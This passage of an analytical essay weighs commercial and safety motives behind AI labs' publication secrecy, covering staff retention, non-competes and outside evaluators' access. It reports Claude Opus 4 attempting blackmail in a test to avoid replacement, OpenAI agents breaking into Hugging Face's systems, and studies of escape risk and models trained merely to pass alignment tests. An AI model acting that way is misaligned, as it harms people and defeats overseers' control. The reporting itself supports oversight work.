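Salaries don't include the value of shares. In June 2026 investors expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public soon, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted that their shares could rise by more than those of companies already public. An Anthropic employee who turned down cash from Meta may therefore have made a good financial decision. Google responded to competitors' offers by giving some DeepMind researchers stock awards that they could cash in sooner than usual, according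 to Kahn. These awards fit the prediction that a lab that restricts papers must pay more, but Google would have had to respond to Meta's offers whatever its publishing rules were.

Computing power is a less convincing explanation for why DeepMind lost researchers. Smith cites an estimate that Google would have five times as much as OpenAI by the end of 2023. If researchers chose labs mostly for their computing power, they should have been moving to Google. But researchers care more about how much their own project gets, and a small lab that puts everything into one model might give them more.

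Axios lists four things top researchers weigh when they choose a lab: money, computing power, the lab's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Publishing isn't on this list either. Some people leave over how a company uses its technology. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes trying in February 2026 to persuade Google to stop supplying the US Department of Homeland Security.

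SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to factors including flexible working, a popular product and researchers' freedom to decide how they work. That freedom may be much of what people once wanted from an open lab. In the 2010s, scientists who wanted to choose their own problems in industry usually joined labs that also published, so it was hard to tell whether they valued the freedom or the publishing more. Anthropic has done well while offering a good deal of freedom but less opportunity to publish.

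Openness may also help more with hiring than with retention. SignalFire compared more than 20 technology companies and found that those most active in releasing open-source code kept their engineers for slightly less time. The correlation was −0.27, too weak to mean much with so few companies. However, the more active companies attracted stronger engineers. Releasing code differs from publishing research, but both give employees a public record they can show to other employers.

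### Contracts that delay departures

A lab can also use contracts to keep people. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's competitors relied on strict non-compete terms as well as high pay. These terms forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after they leave. Some senior DeepMind researchers in Britain had to wait a full year on paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards.

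Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, said DeepMind employees wrote to him every week "in despair" about their non-compete terms. He was recruiting for a competitor at the time, so he had a reason to make the terms look bad. British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, while California does not enforce them at all. Some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California before changing jobs.

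Non-competes reinforce secrecy. If a method gives DeepMind a six-month lead, a researcher who has to wait a year before joining a competitor can't bring much of that lead with them. Non-competes also make the departure figures harder to interpret. Someone who resigned over the embargo in spring 2025 might not have appeared at another lab until spring 2026, and others may have stayed only because a year away from such a fast-moving field would have set them back too far.

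### Why LeCun left Meta

LeCun's own departure from Meta looks at first like the best example of a scientist leaving over publication. In October 2025, shortly after Meta introduced an extra review for FAIR papers, The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* described a dispute between him and the company. The next month he announced he would leave at the end of the year.

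But LeCun had several other reasons to leave. He had considered resigning in September, partly because Meta had appointed Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* adds that he had struggled to get money for fundamental research, lost influence inside the company, and disagreed with Zuckerberg about the Trump administration.

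Explaining his departure to the Financial Times, LeCun said that he considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and that Meta's new recruits were completely committed to them. He also objected to his new boss, Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old with no research experience. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he said. According to The Next Web (2026), he also believed that he could build a better kind of AI faster outside Meta. He seems unlikely to have stayed if Meta had dropped the review and changed nothing else, though the review was probably another sign that the company no longer wanted the lab he had built.

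### What the open start-ups have published

#### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises to publish its findings and release much of its code. It announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion (AMI Labs, *Official launch*, 2026). Hawley (2026), in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines*, doubts that the promise will last and thinks so much investment may bring commercial pressure sooner. The company had no product or revenue then, but it plans to license its technology, and LeCun has suggested Meta could be one of its first customers, according to Built In.

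So far AMI Labs has kept its word. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes several papers from October 2026, all based on JEPA. This is LeCun's design for systems that predict what will happen in an abstract summary of a scene instead of predicting every pixel or word. One paper stacks several of these predictors, so that the upper levels plan further ahead and set goals for the lower ones. When a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The team released the code with the paper. A second project, RoboJEPA, trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters for several kinds of robot.

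The maze paper lists AMI Labs as the employer of all five authors. Until then, most papers from the company's staff had been tied to their previous jobs, often at Meta, so the company has only begun to publish its own work. The lead author is one of LeCun's doctoral students at New York University and joined the company as an intern in May. A student needs papers to graduate, so a secretive lab would have had more trouble offering him a useful internship. Other recruits may have come for LeCun or his approach to AI, and might have come without the promise to publish.

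#### Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and promised to publish papers, technical blog posts and code often. That autumn the company explained on its blog why a language model can give different answers to the same question even with its randomness turned off, and how to fix the problem. Other posts covered ways to adapt a large model, and to train a small model from a larger one, with less computing power. They were detailed enough for outsiders to use the methods. The company also released example code for Tinker, its service for customising models. Publishing methods that help people adapt existing models may bring in customers for Tinker.

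Some of the founders left despite the promise. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph, the company's technology chief, was dismissed for reasons that he and the company dispute. He returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had left again by June. These cases are too few and too different to support much of a conclusion about publishing, but they show that senior people will move from a lab that advertises openness to one that is more secretive.

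Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. When the company raised $2 billion in October 2025, it had not yet released a frontier model. It promised to release the weights of its most capable models but planned to keep most of its training data and the full training process private. A researcher who joined Reflection to work in the open might therefore find that the company released the finished model but kept much of their own work secret.

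### How to separate publication rules from pay

The embargo applied to some papers on generative AI, so it should have affected DeepMind's language-model researchers more than its roboticists or biologists. But competitors were also making their biggest offers to language-model researchers. One could remove the effect of those offers by comparing DeepMind with a lab that faced the same market and did not change its rules. OpenAI might be suitable because it had become secretive earlier. The figures below are invented.

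| Share of researchers leaving each year | Before the embargo | After the embargo | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, generative AI | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| DeepMind, other fields | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Comparison lab, generative AI | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Comparison lab, other fields | 6% | 8% | 2 points |

At DeepMind, departures rose by 7 points more in generative AI than in other fields. At the comparison lab the difference was 4 points, which would reflect the market for language-model researchers. The remaining 3 points would be an estimate of the embargo's effect, but only if competitors tried equally hard to recruit from both labs. The calculation should use resignation dates, because non-competes can delay the start of a new job.

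Competing job offers would be even better evidence. Stern compared several offers made to the same biologist, and someone could do the same for AI researchers by recording the salary, shares, computing power and publication terms of each offer, including the ones they turned down. The labs and their recruiters have much of this information but little reason to share it. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 may also provide evidence. If many of its researchers leave once they can sell their shares, money was probably a large part of why they stayed.

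A simpler test needs only public records. Researchers who left DeepMind because of the embargo should have published more than the colleagues who stayed, both before they left and in their new jobs. If most of those who left publish even less at Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, they probably left for another reason.

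## Is safety or commerce the reason for secrecy?

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Elon Musk to warn him about open-source AI. Musk and his OpenAI co-founders had been praising openness in interviews. Hassabis wrote that openness would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. He pointed Musk to "Should AI Be Open?", a recent essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

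Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever replied. The essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sutskever accepted that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". But he added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The exchange later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

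Sutskever gave hiring as the reason for OpenAI to be open at the time and safety as the reason to become secretive later. OpenAI did need help with hiring. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, while Google was paying one of the scientists OpenAI wanted $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares each year.

OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in a post about the lawsuit, but the quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment, which was the less idealistic half of the argument. The cut may have been innocent, since OpenAI mainly wanted to show that Musk had agreed to less openness.

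Hassabis also had mixed interests. His lab, DeepMind, competed with OpenAI for the same few researchers, and openness was part of what OpenAI could offer them. He was not against publishing in general, since DeepMind described its Go program AlphaGo in *Nature* later that month.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's design. The timing of OpenAI's retreat from openness doesn't show which reason mattered more, because its models became both more dangerous and more profitable to keep secret as they improved. As OpenAI became famous, it also had less need to publish papers to attract staff.

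### Decisions that could separate the motives

A lab that fears misuse and a lab that wants to protect its profits will both withhold a powerful new training method, but they should disagree about whether to publish some other findings. What a lab withholds also depends on which safety risk worries it, because a lab that wants to avoid speeding up AI will withhold even methods that no criminal could use.

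| Finding | Lab worried about misuse | Lab worried about faster AI progress | Lab protecting its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless method that would help rivals | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Evidence that its own models behave badly | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Technique that would make rivals' models safer | Publish | Publish, unless it also makes them much more capable | Withhold if it gives the lab's product an advantage |
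| Dangerous discovery unrelated to its products | Withhold | No strong reason either way | Publish if it brings prestige |

These are tendencies, and a clever commercial lab would sometimes depart from them. It might publish embarrassing results to win the trust of customers and regulators, or hide a dangerous discovery for fear of lawsuits. Managers may also sincerely believe whichever reason suits the company.

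Concern about profits or the pace of AI would explain some of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 better than fear of misuse. The number of parameters, for example, could help a competitor plan its own model but is almost useless to a fraudster. But Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have kept their attacks on encryption secret more out of concern about misuse, since publishing them would have brought a lot of prestige and told competitors little about building models.

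Anthropic's refusal to publish capability research fits both its safety policy and its commercial interests, so what labs publish about safety is better evidence.

### Safety techniques that rivals can copy

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one category.

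| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safer designs and removing dangerous knowledge | 10 |
| Deliberately building models that misbehave, to study them | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

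Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research could benefit a company, considering its reputation, the cost of meeting regulations, and the usefulness of its products. Training on people's judgements does well on these measures because it makes chatbots more helpful and keeps them from insulting customers. So the companies published most on a subject that helped them sell their products.

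This suggests that business interests influence which safety problems the labs study, but it doesn't show that the labs hide the solutions. A lab that wanted to keep useful safety techniques from its rivals would likely have published little on human feedback, but the three labs published more on it than on anything else.

Paper counts can't establish whether safety or commerce is the reason for secrecy, though, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they left unpublished. Suppose the labs finished 100 projects on human feedback and published 31, and finished 20 on interpretability and published 19. They would be withholding most of their commercially useful safety work and sharing nearly all the rest. But the counts would be the same if they had finished only those 50 projects and published them all.

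Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might not publish safety work. If the work also makes models more capable, publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Details of a defence can help people get around it, a worry that applies to some work on robustness but hardly at all to interpretability. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

Constitutional AI is a useful case because it was both a safety technique and a commercial one. A model criticises answers by comparing them with a written list of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings that companies otherwise have to pay for. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, although it could help any competitor train a chatbot more cheaply. A lab concerned only with its lead would have kept it secret. But Anthropic did not launch its Claude chatbot until March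 2023, so it had few customers to lose.

The analysis of incentives also leaves out the companies' values. Delaney and colleagues note that all three labs were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but could not tell how this would affect the labs' choice of research. They also thought the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. Their study can therefore show where profit and safety favor the same choice, but not how much the founders' concerns added.

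### Harm that appears after release

Publishing on interpretability carries little commercial risk, because a paper about the inner workings of a model rarely puts customers off. Research on whether a chatbot misleads patients or gives bad financial advice is more likely to. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined how often companies publish this kind of work.

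"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, it classifies 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, including 383 from the companies. A search of titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems, including medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation, false answers and copyright, found that only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with these subjects. The companies concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, and by the end of the period only the universities were paying attention to ethics and bias.

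Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that could hurt sales or invite regulation. They point out that Anthropic has published accounts of criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns. Such reports are valuable, but most of the blame in them falls on the criminals. A company has more to lose from a paper showing that its product harms people who use it as intended.

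However, the figure for the universities was only 6%, and they had no product to protect. Academics may have published little because they couldn't see how people used the products. The companies hold the conversation records and failure reports, and Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships often require the company's approval to publish. The companies had the data but may have lacked motivation, so the similar percentages could have different causes. The study doesn't show whether this or a general lack of interest in the subject explains the figures.

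The study also excluded system cards, the documents that companies release with a new model to describe its tests and risks. This is a serious gap for judging motives, since companies have put some of their most embarrassing findings there. A keyword search of titles and abstracts would miss a paper that discussed misleading medical answers only in its results. The evidence slightly favours a commercial explanation for what companies choose to study.

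### Publishing embarrassing results

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being replaced. Anthropic could have mentioned this only vaguely. Someone at the company told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic wanted to pressure all labs to become safer, which it calls a "race to the top".

The disclosure brought alarming headlines, but Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for caution, so it may have gained more trust than it lost. Fortune worried that the reaction would lead other companies to disclose less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 the month before without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That decision suggests that not every lab gains commercially from such candour.

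That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that the tests found flaws in both companies' products. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. According to VentureBeat, the tests showed OpenAI's o3 model to be better aligned than Claude.

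Anthropic had no obvious direct commercial reason to help show that a competitor's model behaved better than its own. This is probably the best example of a lab publishing safety work to its own disadvantage, though the disadvantage was small because few customers choose a model based on an alignment test. Anthropic argued that labs should share their findings because no single team could think of all the useful tests. It also expected such projects to remain a small part of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

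OpenAI faced a more damaging investigation in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research examine what had happened. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than a thousand of the agents' logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said they had marked every omission that was important to their conclusions.

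A company that cared only about its image would probably have offered much less access. But OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret, because the victim was another company. An outside report may also have been the best way to regain trust. OpenAI's willingness to publish would be stronger evidence of a safety motive if nobody else had known about the incident.

There is also evidence for commercial motives. DeepMind researchers have reported reluctance to release papers that made Gemini look bad. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same day, Anthropic announced that it would give wide access to an organisation that had examined the incidents at OpenAI. It therefore accepted outside examination but chose its examiner,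 and that choice has some value to a company.

### Control over what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people who knew about the talks, reported on 13 October that both companies had sought control over publication to protect their trade secrets.

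To stop evaluators from taking secrets to competitors, the companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from being embedded at two labs at once. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, told Reuters that a company's most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments over what to remove.

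Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators state when the cuts were large.

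The replies make the original account sound less sinister, but they don't contradict it. A company with the right to approve a new evaluator's report can block findings it dislikes as well as trade secrets. The right to remove confidential details is narrower, but how much narrower depends on who decides what is confidential.

Two days after the article appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access much like an employee's. The company was unusually direct about why it couldn't publish everything itself, saying that some information could help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six Independent Evaluators Move into Anthropic", 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their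 conclusions.

#### What METR could and couldn't say

The first results from this arrangement appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would presumably have preferred a more favorable verdict, so it seems to have kept its promise not to veto conclusions.

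Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation could reflect worry about either a dangerous race or market share. The contract still let METR disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered to the findings.

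A more telling difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

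Neither safety nor the protection of trade secrets explains the vaguer wording very well, because neither a criminal nor a competitor could build anything with the knowledge that the estimate was 1.97. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming the public or regulators, or its writers may have summarised an uncertain estimate badly. The public statement was also consistent with the central estimate, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the comparison, which a company determined to hide it would not have done.

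Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. The later study of Anthropic required far heavier cuts, probably because it examined how quickly the company was improving its models. Labs seem able to share much more about how their models might misbehave than about how they make progress.

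### Disclosures that would help

The evidence is good enough to reject profit alone or fear of misuse alone as the reason for secrecy. A company interested only in profit would probably not have helped publish a test on which a competitor's model did best, and fear of misuse alone doesn't explain why labs keep model sizes and training costs secret. The two motives that matter most for methods, protecting commercial secrets and slowing other developers, are much harder to tell apart.

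A lab could record why it refuses each paper or removes a passage, distinguishing between concerns about misuse, faster AI progress and competition. An evaluator with access similar to an employee's could then check a sample. If the lab said it withheld 40 papers because of misuse, but the evaluator could think of a harmful use for only ten, that would suggest the lab had another motive for withholding the other 30. The evaluator could publish these totals without describing any of the methods.

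Setting a date to review each decision to withhold something would also help. A software flaw is much less dangerous once defenders have fixed it, and a training method loses its commercial value once competitors have found it too. If a lab still withholds an attack after everyone has installed the fix, preventing misuse is no longer a good explanation.

Evaluators' conclusions are less useful without the evidence behind them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. If outsiders see only the conclusions, they can't improve the methods or tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a weak argument. The source of an evaluator's funding also matters. Stanciuc (2026) reports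 in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is funding its evaluator Accenture, and has itself said that pooled or government money would be better.

Better technology can remove some excuses for secrecy. In 2026 the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini inside a secure computing environment, where Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. The test was a pilot and may not have produced enough results to support one. If the results of larger tests like this also stay private, Google will not be able to give the risk of exposing its weights as the reason.

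To tell whether a lab keeps its training methods secret to slow the race or to win it, one has to look at whether it makes other sacrifices to slow down, because secrecy can make money. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety. A real slowdown would cost them money. METR's team could compare such a claim with Anthropic's internal records, but the records that would prove it are largely about computing and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.
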